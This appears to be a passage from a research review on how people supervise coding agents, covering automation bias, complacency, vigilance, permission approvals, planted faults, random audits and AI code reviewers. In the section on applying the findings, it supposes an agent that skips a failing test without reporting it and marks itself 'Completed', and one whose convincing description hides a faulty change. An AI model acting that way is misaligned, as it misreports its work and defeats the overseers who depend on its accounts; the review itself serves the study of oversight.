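If better models save this much time, we might expect developers to finish more work when they get one. Hua (2026) tested this in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, using a 19-day suspension of Fable 5. A US export control directive cut off access to the model on 12 June 2026, three days after its release. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of coding models.

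Hua followed the public pull requests of 297 people who had used Fable 5 and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than during the suspension (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The Fable 5 users didn't visibly slow down during the suspension either. They each averaged 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 once access returned.

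The share of merged pull requests is a poor test of speed. Before Fable 5 came out, over 90% of these developers' pull requests were already merged within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, developers merged their own pull requests in 95% of cases. A developer could have written each change in half the time and had the same merge rate.

The number of merged pull requests per week is a better test, and Hua measured it across six upgrades to other Claude models. Developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. If an upgrade had halved the time each pull request took, and developers had spent the saved time on more requests of the same size, the increase would have been far larger.

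This doesn't contradict METR's pilot. None of the six upgrades was the one from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and Hua looked at only the first week after each upgrade, when developers may still have been learning what the new model could do. They may also have made larger changes, taken on harder tasks or stopped work earlier. A gain on a set task evidently doesn't always lead to more merged work within a week, even when the same developers move to a model that scores 5 to 18 points higher on the benchmark.

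## The view that people stop checking automation that usually works

A person supervising coding agents has to decide which of their changes to accept, and may get worse at this over time because people tend to check a system less once it has worked well for a while. The evidence comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Most of it predates coding agents by decades, and researchers gathered much of it with simulated cockpits and radar displays.

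Researchers distinguish several ways of missing a fault. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a supervisor merges a change because the agent's summary describes it as correct. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less because it has usually been right, as when a supervisor skims today's pull request because last week's were all fine. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare events the longer one watches for them, and it happens whether or not a machine is helping.

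### Following an automated aid

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the automation didn't flag it, which is called an omission error. It can also lead them to follow a wrong instruction from the automation without checking it, or despite evidence against it, which is called a commission error.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a founding experiment on both errors. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them the aid could make mistakes but the map and gauges were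 always accurate.

The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Yet those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, so people can evidently leave the checking to a system they distrust.

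The aid also helped. The table shows average correct responses, and the figures in its last row follow from the others.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 wrong instructions from the aid | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid made fewer errors overall, but more than half of their errors came on the 12 occasions when the aid was wrong. A supervisor with a good agent could similarly get better code on average, with defects concentrated where the agent's account of its work is wrong.

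In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found no benefit from adding a second person to the crew, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or telling students that they must verify. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59 but had no effect on omissions. In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that experts are also prone to automation bias and that training and instructions can't prevent it, though Skitka's result suggests that some training can reduce it.

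The effect has since appeared with modern AI. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when an AI system gave them a wrong assessment. The evidence on code is less direct. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) cite research in which reviewers with AI help found more minor problems but not a greater number of serious ones. They suggest that automated comments may draw attention to the easier problems. That would resemble an omission error, although the reviewers did not find fewer serious problems than before.

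### Relaxing when the automation is consistent

The main early experiment on complacency tested whether people check less when a system fails at a steady rate. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen. Participants steered a symbol and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. In every ten-minute block, the gauges showed 16 malfunctions. The computer corrected most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and correct each of the others.

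For one group, the computer's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half of this group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For another group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. Over the whole experiment, the computer left both groups about the same number of malfunctions to find. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but they also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

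In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of the computer's misses they caught. From the second block on, the group whose computer varied in reliability caught more, and after the fourth block it caught over 80%. The group with constant reliability kept catching only a small share. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned the automatic correction off. The constant-reliability group then improved, but it still caught fewer malfunctions than the other group.

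Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the experiment in 1993, together with a comparison in which people only had to watch the gauges. People then detected the computer's misses very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the computer's reliability was constant. Complacency in this setting therefore seems to depend on having other work to do. Someone with three coding sessions open always has other work, and the session that has given no trouble is easy to neglect.

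The experiment gives less support to the idea that better automation makes people check less. People whose computer had constant reliability did about equally badly whether it caught 56% or 88% of malfunctions. Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency could also be a problem at 99% reliability, but they did not test systems that reliable. With only 24 people across all the conditions, they could also have missed a moderate difference between the two levels they tested.

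### Watching for something rare

Research on vigilance began with radar in the Second World War. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, describes British airborne observers who searched for German submarines during long patrols over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched.

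The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step every second, and had to report each time it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. The observers' accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch.

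A half-hour break restored performance completely. In another version, a telephone message after an hour encouraged observers to try harder, and they improved sharply. But telling observers in advance to expect more signals at a certain point in the watch made no difference when Mackworth tried it, so apparently knowing when to pay attention did not keep them attentive.

Rarity can make people miss things even when nothing on the screen disappears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) varied how often a bag contained a target item in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the items when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This increase in misses is called the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of the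 same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and describes it as hard to reduce. In real cancer screening and baggage checks, well below 1% of cases have something to find, as Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

The baggage task is a better model for code review than Mackworth's clock. A skipped step on the clock is over in a second, whereas a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains. So people who miss rare items could have looked for longer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that nothing is there. A code reviewer who did the same would open fewer of the changed files in a pull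 request and approve it sooner.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that some misses happen because someone who has pressed the "absent" key hundreds of times presses it again too soon, out of habit. Letting people correct their last answer could help with those misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that searchers' minds wander more often when there is rarely anything to find. A chance to correct the answer would not help someone who never noticed the target.

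### Failing to see a fault and hesitating to report it

A reviewer's catch rate can fall because they have become worse at recognising defects or because they now need stronger evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms.

Suppose a reviewer examines 100 faulty pull requests and 100 sound ones. Objecting to a faulty one is a hit, and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate here corresponds to the catch rate. Sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty code from sound code, is

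d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the reviewer objects to faulty and sound code at the same rate, d′ is 0. It rises as the reviewer gets better at telling the two apart.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
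|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 |
| Later, if less willing to object | 60% | 3% | 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13 |
| Later, if less able to tell | 60% | 10% | 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 |

In both of the later cases, the reviewer misses 40 faulty pull requests instead of 20. If false alarms fall from 10% to 3%, d′ stays near 2.1. The reviewer can still tell good code from bad as well as before but has become less willing to report a problem, known in the theory as a more conservative criterion. If false alarms stay at 10%, d′ falls, which means the reviewer has lost sensitivity.

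Missed defects harm the software's users whatever the cause, but the right remedy depends on the cause. A rest might help a reviewer who has become worse at spotting defects, while one who hesitates to object may need a lower threshold for asking questions, or a reminder of the harm a missed defect can do.

Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about whether the vigilance decrement comes from a loss of sensitivity or a more conservative criterion. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the dispute. Early work by Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory pointed to a more conservative criterion, while other experiments found a loss of sensitivity. In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell during a watch. The average effect was substantial, at 0.71 on a standardised scale.

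Thomson and colleagues later objected that many vigilance tasks are too easy to support this conclusion. If people raise almost no false alarms at the start, their false-alarm rate can hardly fall. Suppose an observer sees 100 harmless events early in the watch and 100 late in it, and raises no false alarms in either period. Because z(0%) is minus infinity, a researcher might replace the 0% with a small figure such as 0.5%. If the hit rate drops from 80% to 60%, the calculated d′ falls from 3.42 to 2.83, even if the observer has only become more cautious.

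To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to the names of four-legged animals. For some participants, they mixed in the names of other animals, which were easier to confuse with the targets and produced more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to the two kinds of animal names, the criterion still shifted but the loss of sensitivity disappeared.

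Fraulini and colleagues disputed Thomson's methods and reasoning. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think it unwarranted to reject them all. They also describe a re-analysis of a large data set in which the apparent loss of sensitivity came from lapses, moments when people failed to respond. A supervisor can miss a test failure through such a lapse without having poorer judgement or a stricter criterion for reporting problems.

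According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, true losses of sensitivity occur mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, a fast pace or a heavy load on memory. Reviewing a large code change takes memory too, so some loss of sensitivity is plausible, but the experiments used much simpler material than code.

Low prevalence also seems to reduce people's willingness to report a target more than their ability to see one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that hits and false alarms both fall as targets become rarer. However, someone who chooses to open fewer files will miss defects they would have recognised at once, so a reluctance to search can look much like a reluctance to report.

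### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studied how people monitor machines, argued that an operator who misses a fault is not necessarily complacent. An operator with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, and should look less often at the ones that seldom fail. Even an operator who follows the best schedule for checking them will miss some faults. On their account, an operator is complacent only if they check less often than that schedule requires.

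The same reasoning applies to code. Let p be the chance that a change is faulty, c the chance that a review will catch the fault, L the time a missed fault would cost and t the time the review takes. The review pays for itself if

p × c × L > t

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are faulty, and reviewing each change takes 20 minutes and catches half of the faults. If a missed fault takes five hours to fix, each review saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 300 = 3 minutes of repair time, so skipping it is sensible. In a payment system where a missed fault takes 100 hours to fix, each review saves an average of 60 minutes and is well worth doing.

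A more conservative criterion can also be reasonable. If 10 of 1,000 pull requests are faulty, the shift in the earlier example, from 80% hits and 10% false alarms to 60% and 3%, lets two more faulty requests through but spares the team about 69 false alarms. If each false alarm wastes half an hour, the shift saves about 35 hours, so it is worthwhile unless each extra missed fault wastes more than about 17 hours.

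Long and colleagues interviewed one participant who no longer looked at code. Nobody can say whether this was complacent without knowing how often the participant's agents failed and how much harm a failure would have done.

Still, the experiments suggest that people do not adjust their checking so carefully. In Parasuraman's study, the computer with constant low reliability missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes, and the one with constant high reliability missed two. The two groups caught similar shares of the missed malfunctions, but people who matched their attention to the risk would have watched the worse computer more closely. Skitka's students could have avoided many commission errors by glancing at a gauge on the same screen, although the flying task competed for their attention.

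Supervisors also need to know p, and they learn about it mainly from the defects that get noticed. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes, 10 of them contain silent defects, and only one defect has caused trouble so far. The supervisor may put the risk at 0.5% when it is really 5%, and then check at a rate that would be reasonable for a much better agent. Klein and Feltmate report Mackworth's finding that telling observers how they were doing could reduce or remove the decline in their performance. Software teams often get this information months late or not at all.

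### Which findings apply to coding agents

Supervisors of parallel agents work under several of the conditions that produced complacency in the laboratory. They have competing tasks, and a good agent can succeed many times in a row. Claude Code's list of sessions serves much the same purpose as the monitoring aid in Skitka's cockpit. If an agent skips a failing test without reporting it and its session moves to "Completed", a supervisor who opens only the sessions marked as needing help will make an omission error. If the agent reports that the test is out of date and recommends deleting it, a supervisor who agrees without checking the requirement may make a commission error.

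Whether faults are rare enough to produce a low-prevalence effect depends on the agent and the work. A supervisor who has to send back every third change is often reminded to check, but the reminders come from faults that are easy to notice. Silent defects may be rare among the same changes, so the supervisor can watch for broken layouts and crashes and still not look for a missing warning in a data import.

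The vigilance decrement is harder to apply to code review. Mackworth's observers waited for one known signal, could not control the pace, and lost the signal if they looked away. A code reviewer sets the pace, can reread earlier lines, and looks for many kinds of fault, most of which nobody has described in advance. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, distinguish vigilance, which is monitoring for rare events, from sustained attention, which requires continuous active processing. They compare vigilance to driving on an empty motorway and sustained attention to driving through a city at rush hour. Watching a list of sessions is closer to vigilance, and reading a pull request is closer to sustained attention.

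They also cite evidence that people perform better when they control the pace, and a study of mammogram reading that found no loss of sensitivity over time. The half-hour limit from the clock test is therefore a poor guide to how long someone can review code. Some psychologists even argue that experimenters cause the decline in performance by imposing a dull task that nobody would choose. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that people supervising automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions.

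*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. They missed signals throughout, but their performance declined little or not at all. If the same happens with many coding sessions, a supervisor could miss things all day without noticing a decline late in the day that would alert them to the problem.

In the cockpit experiments, anyone who checked could find the right answer on an accurate gauge. Code has no equivalent, and tests, which come closest, don't reveal silent defects. Even a careful reviewer may miss these defects because the change is hard to understand, not because of complacency. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also points out that a reviewer can seem ineffective when the interface has hidden the evidence they needed. The cockpit error rates therefore can't serve as estimates for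 code. An experiment that planted silent defects in agents' work, covered in a later section, is better evidence.

### Approving an agent's requests for permission

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Developers who approve nearly every request may still be reading them, because most requests are harmless, such as running the tests or listing the files in a folder, and an attentive developer would approve those too.

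Imagine 1,000 requests, 5 of them harmful, and three developers who approve every harmless request.

| Developer | Harmful requests refused | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every request and catches all the harmful ones | 5 of 5 | 99.5% |
| Reads some requests | 2 of 5 | 99.8% |
| Reads none | 0 of 5 | 100% |

The approval rates differ by half a percentage point at most, although one developer stops every harmful action and another stops none. An approval rate of 99% or more is therefore weak evidence of complacency. A more useful measure is the hit rate, the share of harmful requests that developers refuse. To calculate it, researchers have to know which requests were harmful. They can do this by planting some, for example, which the next section discusses as a remedy.

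Response times would give a little more evidence of whether developers read what they approve. A developer who approves a long, unfamiliar command in half a second has probably not read it, but half a second may be enough to recognise a test command that comes up twenty times a day.

Developers may well miss many harmful requests because such requests are rare. If 5 in 1,000 requests were harmful, they would be half as common as the targets in Wolfe's rarest condition, where people missed 30%. These misses would be hard to detect from the approval rate, because catching all 5 harmful requests would lower it by at most half a percentage point.

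## The view that supervision can be organised so that it holds up

A software team doesn't have to rely only on people's attention, which may lapse when a machine usually works. A developer who might approve a dangerous command without reading it can configure the agent so that it cannot run that command. Supporters of the fourth view want more of supervision to work this way. They argue that developers learn where agents fail and adapt, and that good procedures don't depend on a supervisor's impression of how well the checking is going.

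### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that much of oversight happens before an agent writes any code. The developers began by configuring the agent. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another maintained a file that explained the project to it. They then planned the work with the agent, settled the design and divided the job into small pieces they could test separately. One wrote the most important part of the code by hand when the agent's plan kept missing the point.

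The developers seldom watched an agent at work, probably because small tasks finish quickly. They put more effort into reviewing the finished code, and reviewed it more closely when the stakes were higher. A developer whose code had to fit into a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another, who built prototypes for demonstrations, was "okay with letting the agent just run wild". Both choices make sense if a review is worth the time only when a missed fault would have serious consequences.

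To get through their reviews, the developers relied on four rules of thumb. Each saves time, and each can fail.

| Rule of thumb | What the developer can skip | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did what its plan said | Comparing the code with the plan | The agent left out a step |
| Code that passes the tests is correct | Reading the code | Nobody wrote a test for the missing feature |
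| A quick look will reveal problems | Reading in detail | The faulty line looks normal |
| The agent is probably right about unfamiliar technology | Learning enough to judge | The developer can't recognise a mistake |

One participant released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They read every line, but conceded, "I'm not a judge of Go".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these rules as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. The rule about tests fits the fourth view best, since a team can improve its tests and run them on every change, however tired the supervisor is. One participant proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and stop reading the code. The tests would then have to cover everything the users need, including the warning about skipped records in the earlier data-import example.

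Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group of 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, although 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Many also had safeguards that don't rely on one person's close reading. For example, 53% restricted what their agents could access, and 50% required additional human review for high-risk changes.

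Developers who reviewed code carefully did not show the same care with the actions agents asked to take, such as running a privileged command or opening a file of passwords. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not use more safeguards to compensate. Those who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each developer used agents.

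The percentages are rough because volunteers reported their own habits. Still, they weaken the claim that developers adapt to risk on their own. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines have changed, were less likely to approve four of the more sensitive types of request without checking them.

Software might do some of the adapting for supervisors. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe Hedwig, a coding agent that uses a developer's approvals and refusals to learn when to stop and ask. In a small test that simulated a cautious developer's decisions, Hedwig asked before all four changes that an AI judge marked as needing a check-in, and before two others. Claude Code, following written rules, asked before only two of the four. With a permissive simulated developer, Hedwig asked four times when, according to the judge, it didn't need to.

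Hedwig treats an approval as evidence of trust, so when a developer approves requests without reading them, it asks for approval less often from then on. However, developers can also set fixed rules, such as a ban on editing certain files, that approvals cannot relax.

### What changed after developers adopted agents

If agents made developers complacent, the developers' records might show less effort after adoption. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) looked for such a decline using a difference-in-differences design, which compared 669 developers in 103 projects with a control group of 228 developers from projects with no agent activity.

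After developers adopted agents, their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer. All three measures of testing improved by smaller amounts, and coding effort stayed about the same. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the control projects. Awan therefore attributes the laxer reviews to wider changes in software development and finds no evidence that agents led developers to work less hard.

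The comparison can't detect an effect of AI that reached both groups, and developers in the control projects may have used AI without leaving a trace in the projects' records. If reviews became less thorough everywhere, teams that depend on them have a problem whether or not AI caused it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests and reached a less reassuring conclusion. It followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers were probably not just becoming more lenient in general.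 But Yu and colleagues could not measure the quality of the agents' code, and approving more of it would be reasonable if it had improved.

The clearest sign that open-source developers have adapted is evidence that review has become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of the agents' pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for human-written changes.

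However, Agarwal and colleagues warn that such findings can reverse under equally defensible methods of analysis. The results depend heavily on whether the developer who started an agent counts as an independent reviewer of its code. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. A supervisor who has planned the work with the agent knows it well but may share the agent's mistaken assumptions.

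We can't tell from these records what share of the defects reviewers caught. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 changes are faulty and the reviewer objects to 6 of them. A few months later, the reviewer objects to only 3 faulty changes in 100. If the agent has improved and only 5 changes are now faulty, the catch rate is still 60%. If 10 are still faulty, it has fallen to 30%. The records would show the same number of approvals in both cases, and could show the same number of comments.

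Longer descriptions and extra tests are equally hard to interpret. An agent can write both, so they may be weak evidence of the developer's own effort, and a long test file may check very little. Better evidence of how well people supervise agents has to come from procedures that reveal what the supervisors miss.

### Planting known faults

To measure a catch rate, someone has to know where the faults are. Airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the screener reports them. Similarly, a software team can add a known fault to a correct code change, block it from being merged, and send it for review as if an agent had written it.

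The same method works for permission requests. If a developer refuses 16 of 40 planted harmful requests, the hit rate is 40%. The tool has to intercept any planted command that the developer approves, so that the command does no damage.

Planted faults also make it possible to estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose a team plants 20 faults, and its reviewers find 12 of them along with 15 real ones. They have caught 60% of the planted faults. If they have caught the same share of the real ones, the total number of real faults is

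15 ÷ (12 ÷ 20) = 25

so 10 real faults have slipped through.

This estimate depends on planted and real faults being equally hard to find. If reviewers find real faults only half as often as planted ones, their catch rate for real faults is 30%. In that case, there were 50 real faults and reviewers missed 35. With so few planted faults, chance also affects the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for a catch rate of 12 in 20 runs from about 36% to 81%, which would put the number of real faults between 19 and 42.

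Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, showed that planting faults in code can reveal how many of them even experienced reviewers miss. They recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience and planted 48 faults across 12 programs. In one program, the code for converting numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. Developers who reviewed the programs without AI found a median of half the planted faults, although the longest program had just 528 lines.

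Planted faults can differ from natural ones even when researchers model them on the kinds that reviewers find in real projects, as these researchers did. Two other developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, and the additional problems that reviewers found by hand averaged 1.8.

Silent defects are the hardest to plant realistically, because they often come from unwritten requirements. A team could make a more realistic one by taking a finished change and removing something its users need, such as a warning about skipped records. Planting faults also takes review time away from real changes, although showing reviewers what they missed may improve their later checking.

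### Auditing a random sample

Supervisors usually look hardest at the changes that worry them, so they learn little about defects in the changes that look fine. To correct for this, an auditor with enough time, preferably not the original supervisor, can thoroughly examine a random sample of accepted changes.

Suppose the auditor examines 60 changes and finds no serious defect. The team can't conclude that its agents make none, because the sample may have been lucky. To find how high the defect rate could plausibly be, let p be the share of all changes that contain a serious defect. The chance that 60 randomly chosen changes are all free of them is (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

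(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

The solution is about 4.9%. At any higher defect rate, a sample of 60 would be clean less than one time in twenty. Dividing 3 by the number of audited changes gives nearly the same answer, so doubling the audit roughly halves the bound.

| Changes audited, with no serious defect found | 95% upper bound on the defect rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

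A team that merges 1,000 changes a month could audit 60 of them at random, find no serious defects, and still be merging almost 50 changes a month that have them. Random audits are therefore much better at measuring common defects than at ruling out rare disasters. A team can audit changes to its payment system more heavily than changes to its website's colours, provided it allows for the difference when it calculates an overall defect rate.

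The bound also assumes that the auditor never misses a serious defect. If the auditor catches only half of them, the bound rises to nearly 10%. Planting faults in the audit sample would show what share of them the auditor catches.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, audited a random sample of their own research data. They had collected a large set of software bugs, using AI models for much of the filtering, and checked 40 of them by hand. They judged 37 of the 40 (92.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 97%) to be genuine bugs that a reviewer could have detected. The audit gave them an estimate of the error rate, which they could not have got from a general impression of the data, but the small sample left it quite uncertain.

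An audit lets a team fix only the defects it finds, so it protects users mainly if the team also acts on the estimated defect rate, for example by reviewing more changes when the rate is too high. Few developers seem to check their agents' actions in a similar way; in Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% reported logging or auditing them.

Yu and colleagues suggest a more targeted check, in which a second person looks at the changes approved by any reviewer who has approved many in a row. They also suggest rotating reviewers, so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' work. Both may catch some habitual approval, but changes from long approval runs are not a random sample, so one can't use them to estimate the defect rate for the whole project.

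### Requiring a person's judgement before the AI's

Reviewers who see an AI's review first may check only the parts it flags. A prior-judgement rule requires them to record their own findings before they can open the AI's. This also gives the team a record of what people notice unaided.

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues shows why the order could matter. Some participants reviewed a program by hand, while others started from a review by GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Across 24 reviews of each kind, the participants working by hand commented on 484 different lines. Those who started from GPT-4's review commented on 371, mostly in the places it had mentioned. GPT-4 had identified an average of 42% of the planted faults, and the people who started from its reviews ended with a median of 50%, so they added little of their own.

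Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have finished reviewing. They did not test this order, so their experiment is good evidence of the problem but only indirect evidence for the remedy. A 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they accept an AI's advice can reduce their overreliance on it. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who cite this experiment, count it among the studies that use mostly artificial tasks, and reviewing a large code change takes far more effort than most such tasks.

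That effort is the rule's main weakness. Manual reviews took 42 minutes on average in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, and reading the AI's comments afterwards would add to that. A supervisor with three agents waiting could satisfy the rule by typing "looks fine" and then opening the AI's review. Planted faults would reveal this habit, which would go undetected under the rule alone.

Supervisors of coding agents also usually see the agent's own summary before they see the code, so the summary can influence how they judge the work. To limit this, they can make part of the judgement before the agent starts. For the data import, for example, the supervisor can write down in advance what the finished change must do, including what should happen when it skips a record, so that the agent's summary can't influence the list. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already did much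 of this work when they planned tasks with their agents.

### Adding an automated reviewer

A second AI system can read every change before or after a person does. It doesn't get bored or have other sessions to watch. Only 12% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey relied on another AI tool to review an agent's code, but the best AI reviewers have recently become much better at finding bugs.

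Yang and colleagues tested AI systems on 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. For each bug, they found the pull request that had introduced it and asked an AI system to review that request, without revealing that it contained a bug. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before merging, and the rest came to light later. An AI system got credit for a bug if one of its first five comments identified it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 identified the most bugs, 71.9%, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier.

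| Reviewer | Bugs that people caught before merging | Bugs that people found later | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Both together | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The 50% for people results from the choice of bugs, about half of which the original reviewers had caught, so it doesn't measure how many bugs people usually catch. The benchmark also leaves out any bug that nobody has found. The figures therefore don't prove that AI is a better reviewer than a person, but they do show that it can find many bugs that human reviewers missed, which makes it a useful addition to human review.

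The benchmark also doesn't measure how much time people would lose on unhelpful comments. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), an older model, ChatGPT-4, suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers did on the same 240 pull requests, but found only 10% of the problems those reviewers had reported. About 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems, so a reader would have had to sort these from the other 60%.

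AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that a reader can't recognise from the changed lines alone, which is where silent defects are likely to be. On 800 bugs from two private company projects, detection fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because fewer of those bugs were visible in the changed lines. The systems usually opened the right file but failed to diagnose the fault. In one case, every model accepted a faulty condition because the pull request description and a code comment both described what the condition was supposed to do. An agent that writes a faulty change and a convincing description of it could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

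Yang and colleagues conclude that AI should review code without a person only when the change is narrow and a mistake would do little harm. For anything more consequential, they want an accountable person to make the final decision. That person may not benefit as much from the AI's comments as the benchmark implies. Yang and colleagues cite the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, in which people who started from GPT-4's reviews reported more minor problems but no more of the serious ones. They also saved no time, averaging 56 minutes per review compared with 42 without AI, though a difference of that size could be chance.

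This result partly reflects how weak GPT-4 was as a reviewer. Tufano and colleagues also gave some participants a review that identified every planted fault, and told them that an AI had written it. These participants usually reported all the faults. People who follow an AI's review closely will therefore catch more faults as the AI improves, but they will still tend to miss the ones it misses. A model as good as Claude Opus 5 would probably have raised detection in the same experiment.

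The order of the two reviews therefore affects how much a team gains from having both. Yang and colleagues' 82.1% combines the AI's findings with those of people who hadn't seen them. Of the 1,000 bugs, people caught about 100 that Claude Opus 5 missed. If they had read its comments first and searched less widely, as the participants in the earlier experiment did, they might have missed some of these too.

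## Can people account for their own time when agents run in parallel?

The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much time AI saved them, but they logged their working hours quite accurately. Those hours are hard to log when several agents run at once, because supervisors do other work while they wait and the sessions overlap. Researchers have direct evidence of both problems, and of people using agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Another common explanation, that people mistake low effort for little time, is still mostly conjecture.

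### Waits and overlapping sessions

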